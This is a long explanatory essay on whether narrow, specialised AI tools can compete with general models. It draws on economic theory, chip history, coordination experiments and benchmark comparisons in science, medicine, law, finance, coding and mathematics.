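Zero excess loss is a demanding condition:

- The model must have room for every distinction that any of the tasks requires. If no model of a given design has enough room, some excess loss is unavoidable.
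- The theorem compares models under the best possible use of what they have kept. A real model may preserve a distinction and still fail to use it in its answer.
- The weights must stay the same for all tasks. A company that fine-tunes a separate copy of the model for each trade falls outside the theorem.

Dalla Riva also analyses a model that is penalised for each distinction it keeps, which helps identify where specialists should do best. The model keeps a distinction only if the gain in prediction exceeds β × h, where h is the information needed to record the distinction and β is the penalty per unit of information. If a distinction matters in only a fraction q of the training text, the gain is at most q × h, so the model drops any distinction for which q is smaller than β.

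Suppose β is 0.001 and the difference between two unusual contract clauses matters in one in 10,000 passages in a general collection of text. A general model will drop this distinction. In a collection of legal text, the same difference might matter in one in 100 passages, so a legal specialist could keep it. Dalla Riva uses β as a simplified stand-in for whatever pushes real models toward simplicity. If larger models behave as though β were lower, general models will lose fewer of these rare distinctions as they grow, and specialists will have less of an advantage.

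Direct comparisons of specialised and general models can show how often real systems fall into each case.

### Specialisation as fast adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at any task people can do and to perform useful tasks that people cannot. Despite the title of their paper, they do not recommend systems with confined abilities. They would measure progress by how quickly a system picks up new skills.

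To achieve this, they favour self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and world models, which let a system simulate the results of possible actions. Both methods start with broad learning, and specialisation comes afterward.

A system like this would not be a narrow tool, because it could learn anything somebody chose to teach it, perhaps within hours. Goldfeder and colleagues oppose relying on a single architecture and want engineers to combine specialised modules. That could lead to something like coexistence, with developers building a wider variety of systems. But their argument gives leading developers no reason to stop advancing systems that can learn almost anything.

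### The bitter lesson

In 2019, the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that methods which improve with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a domain. Many people take this "bitter lesson" as a warning against specialisation. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton but distinguish knowledge of a domain from focus on it. As computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

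A developer can train a narrow tool on enormous amounts of data from one domain without writing any expert rules, and Sutton's observation is not an argument against such a tool. The observation is more of a problem for proposals that depend on experts' descriptions of a field.

In one such proposal, *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) want to replace a single giant model with many small language models, each an expert in one domain. They would first build explicit descriptions of each domain, such as a graph of medical facts and how they relate, and then generate training examples from these descriptions. The bitter lesson counts against the first step if people have to build and maintain the descriptions by hand, but it supports the second where a computer can generate and check unlimited examples, as it can with proofs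 in a formal language.

### Performance per unit of cost and energy

Belova and colleagues base much of their case on efficiency. They argue that most of the energy popular AI products use now goes into answering queries, and that models which reason at length before answering have multiplied the computation each query needs. In their design, a small general model would split the user's question into parts and send each part to the relevant expert models. Only those experts would run, which they expect to cut energy use by orders of magnitude and let some systems run on phones.

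A specialist can therefore be worth building even if it performs no better than a general model. It pays once the savings on each answer have covered the cost of development, which happens when

number of answers > development cost / (cost of a general answer − cost of a specialist answer).

Suppose a specialised system costs $2 million to develop and 0.2 cents per answer to run, while a general model costs 2 cents per answer. The specialised system breaks even after about 111 million answers. If the price of a general answer falls to 0.5 cents, the specialised system needs about 667 million answers to break even. A hospital network might reach the first figure but not the second.

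Specialised systems should also be compared with the cheapest general model that can do the job. Harvey already sends bulk legal work to smaller and faster models, and a general model that runs only some of its weights on each input achieves part of the same saving. The design from Belova and colleagues also keeps a general model at the front of the system to interpret each request and pass it on. The design could support replacement if a model with modest ability is enough for this role, but the front model may need to be much more capable if it has to check whether the experts' answers fit together.

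### How computer chips became specialised again

Computer chips are a well-documented case of a general technology losing ground to specialised ones. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) begins with early computers such as ENIAC, which mainly calculated artillery tables. Operators had to rewire it for even a slightly different calculation. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a calculator chip, and Intel decided to make a general processor that software could turn into a calculator or something else. Sales of such processors paid for better ones, which attracted new kinds of customers, and sales to them paid for the next improvement.

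Economists call technologies that develop like this "general-purpose technologies". According to Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, the usual definition requires wide use, rapid improvement, and a tendency to stimulate innovation in the industries that adopt the technology. They add that the link between producers and users can also work in reverse, with slow improvement and weak demand making each other worse.

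Electric motors never entered the first kind of cycle. In the early twentieth century the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could power various appliances, at a time when a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. Universal motors might have become standard, but powerful motors remained expensive and cheap ones weak, so manufacturers put a different motor in each type of appliance. Thompson and Spanuth attribute the difference between motors and computers mainly to how quickly performance per dollar improved.

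A specialised chip starts out faster than general chips but loses its advantage as they improve. In a 2019 brief, Thompson and Spanuth compare a specialised chip with the series of improving general chips that the same money would buy. If general performance starts at 1 and multiplies by g each year, the general chips do (g^T − 1)/ln g units of work over T years. A specialised chip that is s times as fast at the start does s × T. The table shows results for a chip that starts four times as fast, using improvement rates close to those in the brief (48% a year in 2000–2004 and less than 10% after 2008).

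| Yearly improvement in general chips | General chips become faster after | Specialised chip does more work in total over any period up to |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 3.5 years | 6 years |
| 10% | 14.5 years | 24.5 years |

Market size matters because buyers share the fixed cost of designing a specialised chip. With many buyers, each chip costs only as much as a few years' worth of general chips. If there are few, the same money would buy general chips over a longer period, giving them time to catch up and become the better choice.

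The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers Is Ending* (2019) reports a result from Thompson and Spanuth's model that combines the two effects. In 2000–2004, a specialised chip for an application with a market of about 83,000 processors had to be 100 times as fast as a general-purpose one to be worth developing. In 2008–2013, it had to be only twice as fast. They estimate that adapting software costs $11 per line of code, which makes specialised chips harder to justify for large programs.

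When some users switch from general chips to specialised ones, others can follow. With fewer buyers, manufacturers find it harder to pay for improvements to general chips, and the slower progress persuades more users to switch. Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to divide into a "fast lane" of applications with their own chips and a "slow lane" of applications that cannot switch. The slow lane includes tasks with too few users and tasks whose calculations are too irregular for a specialised design. Users who have switched are also hard to win back, because general chips would have to improve by more than they did before the switch.

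Deep learning was among the first applications to move to specialised chips, and the move helped make it competitive. Google designed its Tensor Processing Units for neural network calculations. Specialised hardware has therefore contributed to the success of general AI models. Specialisation at one level of a technology does not have to spread to the next. For example, a chip that only does neural network arithmetic can train a chatbot as easily as a model of proteins.

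### How long a specialist's lead would last in AI

The same reasoning gives a rough way to think about narrow AI tools. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and they assume that performance has a meaningful ratio scale, such as the amount of work of a given quality that a system does per dollar. A narrow tool starts with s times the performance of a general model in its domain and then stays the same. The general model improves by a factor of g each year. It catches up when g^t = s, which gives

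t = ln s / ln g.

| Starting advantage (s) | Lead if g = 4 | Lead if g = 2 | Lead if g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 years | 1 year | 3.8 years |
| 4 | 1 year | 2 years | 7.6 years |
| 10 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 12.6 years |

A specialised tool with a fourfold advantage stays ahead for one year if general models improve fourfold each year, and for 7.6 years if they improve by 20% a year. At the faster rate, raising the initial advantage from fourfold to tenfold adds only about eight months. Development time shortens the period in which the tool is ahead. If the tool takes nine months to build and its developer set the target by comparison with the general model available at the outset, a one-year lead leaves three months to earn back the investment.

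Slower progress in general models would therefore favour narrow tools, even if the tools themselves became no better. A limit on general training runs would restrict general models and also give investors in narrow tools more years to recover their money. This supports Aguirre's expectation that companies facing limits on computing power would turn to more specialised systems.

A chip stays as its maker built it, but an AI developer can keep improving a narrow tool. If the tool starts with an s-fold lead and improves by a factor of h each year, while general models improve by a factor of g, the lead lasts ln s / (ln g − ln h) years. If h is at least as large as g, the lead never ends. With s = 4, g = 4 and h = 2, it lasts two years. If a shortage of chips halved both factors, to g = 2 and h = 1, it would still last two years, because the ratio of g to h would be the same. A slowdown therefore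 helps narrow tools only if it affects general models more.

A company that specialises a general model can repeat its fine-tuning on each new general model, as Harvey could do with whatever succeeds Kimi K3. Its product then improves along with the general models, and its advantage need not run out. The self-reinforcing decline that Thompson and Spanuth describe for chips would happen to general models only if customers moved their money to tools that developers train separately.

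## Experiments on groups choosing between competing standards

Customers and developers may stay with a dominant technology only because each expects the others to stay. David thought such expectations helped QWERTY win, but historical cases rarely show whether this happened, because people still dispute which technology was better. In a laboratory, economists can make one option better from the start and pay people according to what their whole group chooses.

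### A head start for the worse platform

In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) had 80 participants choose between two platforms in groups of four. Each run lasted 15 rounds. For the first five rounds only one platform was available, usually the worse one.

Each group had two people of each of two types. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, who later repeated the experiment, compare them to two buyers and two sellers deciding where to trade. A seller earns more when both buyers are on the same platform, and less when the other seller is there too. In one version, the payoffs after access fees were as follows:

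| Who else is on the participant's platform | Platform A (better) | Platform B (worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody of the other type | 1 | 1 |
| One of the other type | 7 | 5 |
| Both of the other type | 10 | 8 |
| One of the other type and one of the same type | 4 | 2 |
| Everyone | 9 | 7 |

If all four are on B, each earns 7, and anyone who leaves alone earns 1. Staying on B is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Staying on A is also an equilibrium, and there each person earns 9. In theory, a group that starts on B could stay there indefinitely, although all four would prefer A.

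In 60 runs, no group got stuck on the worse platform. When the better platform arrived late and charged a higher fee, it gained users more slowly but still had 90% of users after four rounds, according to a summary from Hossain's university, HKUST (2010). Hossain and Morgan concluded that the QWERTY problem, in which people get stuck on a worse standard, was mostly a worry for theorists. In the Marginal Revolution post *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?*, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested abandoning the theory, except perhaps for languages.

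Bozzo (2009), in a blog reply to Cowen, objected that the experiment left out both features that drive Arthur's model. Payoffs depended only on the current round, so past use never made a platform better, and the two types did not arrive in random order. He is right about Arthur's model, but the experiment is a better test of David's claim about expectations, which is how Hossain and Morgan presented it.

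Even as a test of expectations, the experiment made it easy to leave platform B. A buyer and a seller who move to A together earn 7 each, the same as when everyone was on B, so they lose nothing even if nobody follows. A hospital and a company that makes medical tools might be in this position, but a developer that needs the whole industry to move would not be. Participants could also see from their payoff tables which platform was better, whereas AI developers and their critics disagree about whether general models or narrow tools are better.

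### How one payoff undid the result

Heggedal and Helland recruited 108 students at a Norwegian business school and used Hossain and Morgan's own software and instructions. With the original payoffs they got much the same result. They then raised a single number in the table, the payoff of 8 on platform B, to 19. (They made a similar change in a second version of the game.)

In theory this should make no difference. A seller earns the 19 only when both buyers are on B and the other seller is alone on A. The high payoff cannot last, because the other seller is earning 1 and could earn 7 by returning to B, which would also reduce the 19 to 7. It also doesn't change anyone's best choice, because a seller in that position already earned 8 on B and would have earned 1 on A.

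In practice it made a large difference. The averages below are for the last of each participant's three runs and show how often people chose the better platform once they had a choice.

| Payoffs | Worse platform had the head start | Better platform had the head start |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 99% |
| One payoff raised | 24% | 51% |

Each average comes from only four or five groups, but Heggedal and Helland found that both the raised payoff and the head start had statistically significant effects. In *Competing Matchmakers*, Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) had already seen the better platform stall at 50 to 60% in a version of the game where it was also the riskier choice for someone unsure what the others would do. Heggedal and Helland showed that groups could fail to settle on the better platform even when it was the safer choice.

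However, the failing groups did not lock in to the worse platform. From one round to the next, 27% of participants changed platform, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland explain that people tend to repeat choices that have paid well, so someone who once earned 19 on B keeps going back to it.

They interpret the raised payoff as a temporary high profit, and a similar profit could arise in AI. If one of two leading developers moved to narrow tools, the other would have the customers for general models to itself for a while. That profit might draw the first developer back to general models, so a joint move to narrow tools could fail even if both companies would have been better off completing it.

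### Small costs of switching

Participants in these platform games could switch platforms every round for free, but Ballard and Boosey charged for switching in *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*. They put 266 students at Florida State University into pairs and gave each student two possible platforms. Each platform worked with only one of the partner's two, and neither student knew which. Pairs had a one-in-three chance of starting with a match. If they started with a mismatch, exactly one of them had to switch, because if both switched, they would both pay and still be mismatched.

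Switching platforms cost 0, 10 or 30 points. In half of the treatments, a match always paid each student 190 points a round and a mismatch 120. In the others, a match paid 260 points half the time and 120 otherwise, so a payoff of 120 did not prove that the platforms were incompatible. Students could switch, stay, or set a percentage chance of switching.

| Cost of switching | Students who chose to stay at the start of all four games (reliable payoffs) | Pairs that ever succeeded (reliable payoffs) | Pairs that ever succeeded (uncertain payoffs) |
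|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 100% | 92.9% |
| 10 | 31.3% | 100% | 95.5% |
| 30 | 57.4% | 99.1% | 89.4% |

Students hesitated because each preferred the other to pay the cost of switching, but the cost rarely stopped them. According to Ballard and Boosey's theory, two students who know they have a mismatch should each switch with a probability of about 40% when switching costs 30 points. Exactly one of them then switches in 48% of rounds, only slightly less than the 50% expected when switching is free.

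Paying 30 points, about 17 cents, earned 70 extra points in every later round. AI developers have far more at stake in their data centres and other assets, and they have no such assurance of a quick return. Neither platform was better than the other, so the experiment measures people's reluctance to go first, not their loyalty to an inferior technology.

The uncertain payoffs may be more relevant to AI. After several bad rounds in a row, some students abandoned a match that they knew worked. They improved with practice. When students lost 10 points for switching, half of them always stayed with a working match across all four games, and 84.5% did so in the fourth. A company that moved to narrow tools would also get some disappointing results by chance, but it probably couldn't practice the decision three times first.

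### Temporary incentives

Groups do get stuck in the laboratory when one person can spoil the result for everyone. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, created a trap of this kind and then tried to get people out of it. Four participants acted as employees of a firm, and each chose to spend 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours on a task. Their pay depended on the lowest choice in the group:

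payoff = 200 − 5 × own hours + B × lowest hours in the group.

Here B is a bonus rate. Brandts and Cooper set it at 6 for the first ten rounds. If all four went from 0 hours to 10, each would gain only 10 points, but anyone who went up to 10 while another stayed at 0 would lose 50. The lowest choice was 0 in 71% of the results from these rounds, although a few groups gradually rose to 40.

Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus, B, in most groups. An employee who thinks each of the other three will independently follow with probability p should move up if p³ exceeds 5/B.

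| Bonus rate | Gain if everyone moves from 0 to 10 | Loss if someone stays at 0 | Required chance that each colleague follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 50 | 94% |
| 8 | 30 | 50 | 85% |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 79% |
| 14 | 90 | 50 | 71% |

(The working paper gives 76% for the last row, but its payoff formula yields 71%.)

Groups coordinated better after the bonus increased, and a small increase worked as well as a large one. Groups largely kept their gains when Brandts and Cooper later lowered the bonus, even back to 6. Pausing the game and announcing the same bonus again brought no comparable improvement, so a fresh start was not enough. An increase helped less if the group had been stuck for 20 rounds instead of 10.

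Small subsidies have no effect in Arthur's locked-in market, but small bonuses worked in the laboratory because all four employees already preferred the outcome in which everyone worked 40 hours. They had no reason to expect the others to switch until they were offered a bonus that everyone could see. A modest subsidy for narrow tools could work in the same way only if developers would be better off after a joint switch even without the subsidy.

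Employees could see all four choices after each round, and Brandts and Cooper report that recovery was much less likely in related experiments where people saw only the lowest choice. Developers would similarly need some way to see what their rivals were training. Smaller groups also did better. In earlier experiments with similar games, groups of 14 to 16 people fell to the lowest effort in all seven sessions, while pairs almost always reached the highest. The small number of frontier developers is therefore an advantage.

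### Committed minorities

Some developers might also switch first, without any payment, and hope that others follow. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how large such a minority must be for others to follow in a simple case. They recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants were paired at random, and both typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't.

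Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who had been told to push a different one. In five groups these people made up less than 25% of the total, and all five attempts failed. On average, 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the other five groups the minority made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the other participants adopted the new name. One of the successful minorities had one more person than a minority that failed.

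Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal threshold. Earlier theories and field studies suggested thresholds from 10% to 40%. In their own model, the threshold rises when people take more past encounters into account, but only slightly when people are biased toward the established convention.

A name for a face is useful only because other people use it, so participants lost nothing by dropping the old name after enough others had switched. But a general model can earn money even if only one company makes it. If a quarter of frontier developers switched to narrow tools, the rest might find general models more profitable than before, as the seller who stayed on platform B did.

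### When other people bear the risk

In all of these experiments, the people who chose also received the results, and their choices could not harm outsiders, as general models might.

Suppose a developer earns 10 from a general model and 8 from a narrow tool, whatever its rivals do. The general model also creates a risk with an expected cost of 5, of which the developer bears 1. The developer builds the general model because it nets 9 from it, compared with 8 from the narrow tool, even though the general model is worth 5 to society as a whole and the narrow tool is worth 8.

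This developer does not have a coordination problem, because it would build the general model even if it were certain that every rival had switched to narrow tools. A committed minority therefore could not persuade it to switch. A subsidy of 2 for narrow tools would, but only until the payments stopped. To keep the developer on narrow tools, a government would need a permanent subsidy, a tax or a rule.

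Other developers might prefer narrow tools as long as their rivals also switched, perhaps because they take the risk seriously but fear losing customers. The laboratory results are more encouraging for these developers, since small groups often switched together when every member wanted to and could see the others switching. A single developer without this preference could still make the attempt fail by continuing to build general models and taking the customers the others had given up.

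## Direct comparisons of specialised and general models

A developer that gave up general models would lose few customers if narrow tools did the same jobs better. Researchers have compared specialised and general models on the same tasks in science, medicine, law, finance and programming. Most of the specialised models in these tests are adapted general models, so the results mainly concern specialised products rather than narrow tools. Better evidence about separately trained systems comes from areas such as weather forecasting and cancer screening.

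### Laboratory science

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science. Experts drew the questions from published papers and their own laboratory work, and many of the questions depend on an image such as a spectrum or a microscope picture. The benchmark appeared in August 2026, and in the November revision the 24 general models averaged 37.3%, while the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model from Google, scored highest at 54.9%.

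The four specialised models are a small sample, and all come from one developer, InternLM. Han and colleagues found few other science models that could accept images. They acknowledge that the comparison does not separate specialisation from differences in scale, training and settings. Size is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because one of the four, Intern-S1 Pro, has around a trillion weights. Another, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, scored 29.0%, higher than several general models. Most of the research team works at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among the general models tested.

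The questions also favoured broad knowledge. Nearly half combine two or more of the three disciplines, and a tool limited to chemistry would struggle with many of them. The 28 models averaged 32.0% on the questions that combine disciplines and 38.6% on the rest.

### Two medical tests with opposite results

OpenEvidence answers physicians' questions with references to the medical literature, and the company estimates that 40% of physicians use it. In June 2026, a study in *Nature Medicine* by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone placed OpenEvidence behind general models (described in Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) placed it ahead of them the same month.

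| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Questions | 500 from two public benchmarks, 100 from physicians | 620 from physicians, 187 from a public benchmark |
| Graders | Three AI models for the benchmarks, 12 physicians for the rest | 149 physicians |
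| Better results | General models | OpenEvidence |

In the second study, physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers to questions from their own specialty. Feng and colleagues scored each system by the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence's highest score, +38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources.

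Each kind of model did better on questions that physicians had typed into a product of that kind. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU questions came from a hospital version of ChatGPT and their own came from OpenEvidence. Physicians may use the two for different purposes. Adam Rodman, a physician whom Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and uses a general model for difficult cases.

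Both teams also used HealthBench, a public set of medical questions, and got opposite results there too, so the source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement. Peer reviewers of the NYU study worried that general models had been trained on the benchmark answers. OpenEvidence raised the same objection and accused the NYU researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. Oermann responded that they had disclosed their relevant interests.

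The study that favoured OpenEvidence also has weaknesses. The company ran the survey and paid the physicians who took part. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. Half of those respondents had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among the rest. The median comparison took about two minutes, which is rarely long enough to check an answer's claims. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

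### How much depends on the underlying model

A specialised model inherits most of its ability from the general model it is built on. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents, using a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. DianJin-R1-7B, a financial version of Qwen2.5-7B, scored 15.81%, which was better than Qwen2.5-7B itself. But Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of almost the same size, scored 39.99% without special training in finance.

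The same thing happens in law. *ChJGBench* (2026) asks models to write Chinese court judgments and checks the parts that matter, such as the charge, the sentence and the statutes cited. It contains 3,462 real cases. The average scores, out of 1, include those of two legal models:

| Model | Criminal | Civil | Administrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalOne (legal, 8 billion weights) | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.572 |
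| WisdomInterrogatory (legal) | 0.367 | 0.395 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.801 | 0.730 | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.763 | 0.682 | 0.642 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights) | 0.658 | 0.546 | 0.525 |

LegalOne beat Llama 3.1, an older general model about 50 times its size, on every type of case. It also narrowly beat GPT-5.4 on criminal cases, which may follow more regular patterns than the others, but it fell behind the leading general models on civil and administrative cases. WisdomInterrogatory did badly on every type, and *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) attributes such results to outdated base models. The best of the new legal models trained for that paper scored 0.689 for citing the right statutes, compared with 0.644 for Gemini 3 Pro.

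To measure what specialisation contributes, researchers need to compare a specialised model with its own base. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*. They gave 13 models of 7 to 32 billion weights 45,964 quarterly reports from US companies and asked each model to score how the company's shares would react. They measured how well the scores ranked companies by their actual returns on the first day the market could respond and on the day after. They repeated this with five combinations of information.

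| Finance model | General model | Finance model better, first day | Finance model better, next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fino1-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Fin-R1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Fin-o1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| ODA-Fin-RL-8B | Qwen3-8B | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Llama-Fin-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

(Llama-Fin-8B's actual base is Llama 3, the predecessor of Llama 3.1.)

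The finance models won 18 of 25 comparisons on the first day but only eight on the next. As a group, they had a small, statistically reliable advantage on the first day whenever the models had access to the report, and no reliable advantage afterwards. A general Qwen model scored highest on every measure. Specialisation therefore helped in some cases, but buyers could often have gained as much by choosing a different general model.

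Specialised training can also improve one part of a job and leave another part weak. *RealFin* (2026) tested models on questions from accounting and investment exams. General models got nearly all the best scores on the original questions. When the paper removed necessary information from the questions, financial models got about a fifth of the best scores, because general models tended to guess instead of detecting that information was missing. Yet several financial models scored zero on some kinds of complex calculation in the Chinese exam.

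### Legal research with sources

The closest test for American legal research is Vals' *VLAIR* (2025). Law firms supplied 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing where they came from. Three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, answered accurately 78 to 81% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 80% of the time. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources, probably because they search curated legal databases.

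ChatGPT did better on questions that called for the latest information, which it could find on the open web. Every other participant did markedly worse on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction than on the rest, but ChatGPT did equally well on both. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that breadth helps with problems that span more than one area.

Vals collected the answers in July 2025, so none of the models is current. Vendors could also withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that key companies did not take part and that at least one did but kept its results private. The published scores may therefore overstate how well legal products perform as a group.

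### Similar coding results at a lower price

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its own coding models under the name Composer. In May 2026, Composer 2.5 scored 62 on an index of coding agents, behind only Claude Opus 4.7 (66) and GPT-5.5 (65), according to Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026). At the settings that gave these scores, Opus 4.7 cost $4.10 per task and GPT-5.5 cost $4.82, while the fast version of Composer 2.5 cost $0.44. The general models cost about 10 to 60 times as much as Composer, depending on the version. Composer 2.5 also scored higher than both on Cursor's own benchmark, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, although a company's own benchmark is likely to resemble what it trained for.

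Cursor's Composer is another specialised product built on a general model. Amplifying, which tracks the AI coding market, notes that Cursor starts from Moonshot's open models, though Cursor describes more than 85% of Composer 2.5 as its own work. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained the previous version by first continuing pretraining and then using reinforcement learning on programming tasks in which the model could edit files, run commands and search the web.

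The Chinese company Kuaishou built KAT-Coder-V2 by training five expert versions, including ones for web development, terminal commands and general skills, and then training a single model to reproduce what the experts did. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), the combined model fixed 79.6% of the software problems in a standard test, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kuaishou used specialisation as a step in building a broader model.

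Training on code does not necessarily make a model narrower. *daVinci-Env* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on software engineering tasks, and its score on a basic programming test rose from 61.4% to 90.5%. Its score on one broad knowledge test stayed at 83.6%, and on a harder one it rose from 61.6% to 67.4%. With this positive transfer, a company can sell an excellent coding specialist that still knows about medicine and law, unless its developers deliberately remove those abilities.

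### The Mathematical Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

Mathematics is unusual because specialised systems led at first and general models soon overtook them. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. AlphaProof, which searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check each step, solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, and solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

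Both systems were narrow in what they could do. AlphaProof could only prove statements in Lean, so people had to translate the problems by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them. AlphaGeometry 2 worked only on geometry. But both systems borrowed from general AI, since each contained a language model, and Google had based the one in AlphaGeometry 2 on Gemini.

A year later, Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini instead, and OpenAI used an experimental reasoning model. Each solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points, enough for gold. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI described its model as general-purpose. Google's was also a general model, but Google had trained it on mathematical reasoning and given it worked solutions and hints about Olympiad problems.

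In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. A system that does only mathematics could also get a perfect score, so the result doesn't show that a system is general. The stronger evidence for general models is from 2025, when the company that had built the leading specialised systems got a better result with a general one.

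The specialised systems led this contest for about a year. Google built on their developers' work, using theorem-proving data to train the Gemini version that replaced them. That is good for mathematics but discouraging for anyone who hopes to build a business on a lead in a narrow field, since a general developer can absorb the methods and data that produced it.

### Where narrow tools keep their lead

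Language models have not replaced the specialised systems that predict protein structures and the weather. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in a blind contest to predict protein structures. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) reported that GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute.

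Those comparisons were with other specialised methods, so they don't directly measure a lead over general models. The reason to expect a lead is that these tasks don't suit the way general models produce output. GraphCast takes in weather measurements at more than a million points around the globe and predicts new values for each. A chatbot that writes its answer a few characters at a time is badly suited to this, even if it can answer many questions about meteorology. Chess is similar. The chess program Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second on ordinary hardware, and a general model can play best by running such a program.

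Kerry and Mishra note that most self-driving systems also use models tuned for driving. They list other specialised systems, including Amazon's DeepFleet, which directs the movement of warehouse robots.

Medical imaging offers the best evidence of how much good a narrow tool can do. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

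Radiologists who used the software detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and false alarms did not increase. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with the software, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer (January 2026).

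The trial compared radiologists with and without a narrow tool, so it does not show how a general model would have performed, but it does set a high standard of evidence. The women took part in 2021 and 2022, and the full results came out in 2026. General models went through many versions in that time. A hospital that requires trials of this kind could reasonably keep a proven narrow tool even after a newer general model had beaten it on a benchmark.

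Some narrow methods have already lost to general models. Wang and colleagues also tested a simple statistical model that they fitted to past share returns. Qwen3-32B ranked companies better than it did, without any training on those returns. (Trading firms presumably have much stronger narrow models, which they have no reason to publish.)

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of arranging neural network calculations on a chip to minimise energy use multiplied by running time. DOSA, a method designed for this problem, averaged 80.2, where lower is better. A single agent running on Gemma 4, a general open model from Google, averaged 43.1. The agent could try an arrangement and use the result to choose the next one. General models can therefore sometimes compete with specialised methods in numerical fields that demand precision, such as chip design, when they have software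 that measures their attempts.

### General models that direct other tools

A user can sometimes use both kinds of system together. Kerry and Mishra describe generative AI as a front-end layer, with specialised systems doing much of the work behind it. A general model could look up AlphaFold's prediction for a protein and explain what it means for an experiment. It could also write a proof in Lean and use Lean's checker to verify it.

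A general model needs considerable skill to use specialised tools well. Han and colleagues gave 11 of their models web search, and ten of those could also run code. All 11 improved with tools, from 36.6% to 45.5% for Qwen3.8 Flash, the largest gain, and from 54.9% to 56.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. Adding tools corrected 708 answers but made 250 correct ones wrong. In almost half of the classified failures, the model had combined the tool's output badly with the evidence in the question. Even with tools, Qwen3.8 Flash scored well below Gemini 4 Argon without them, so a modest general model with good tools is useful but not yet a full substitute for a strong one.

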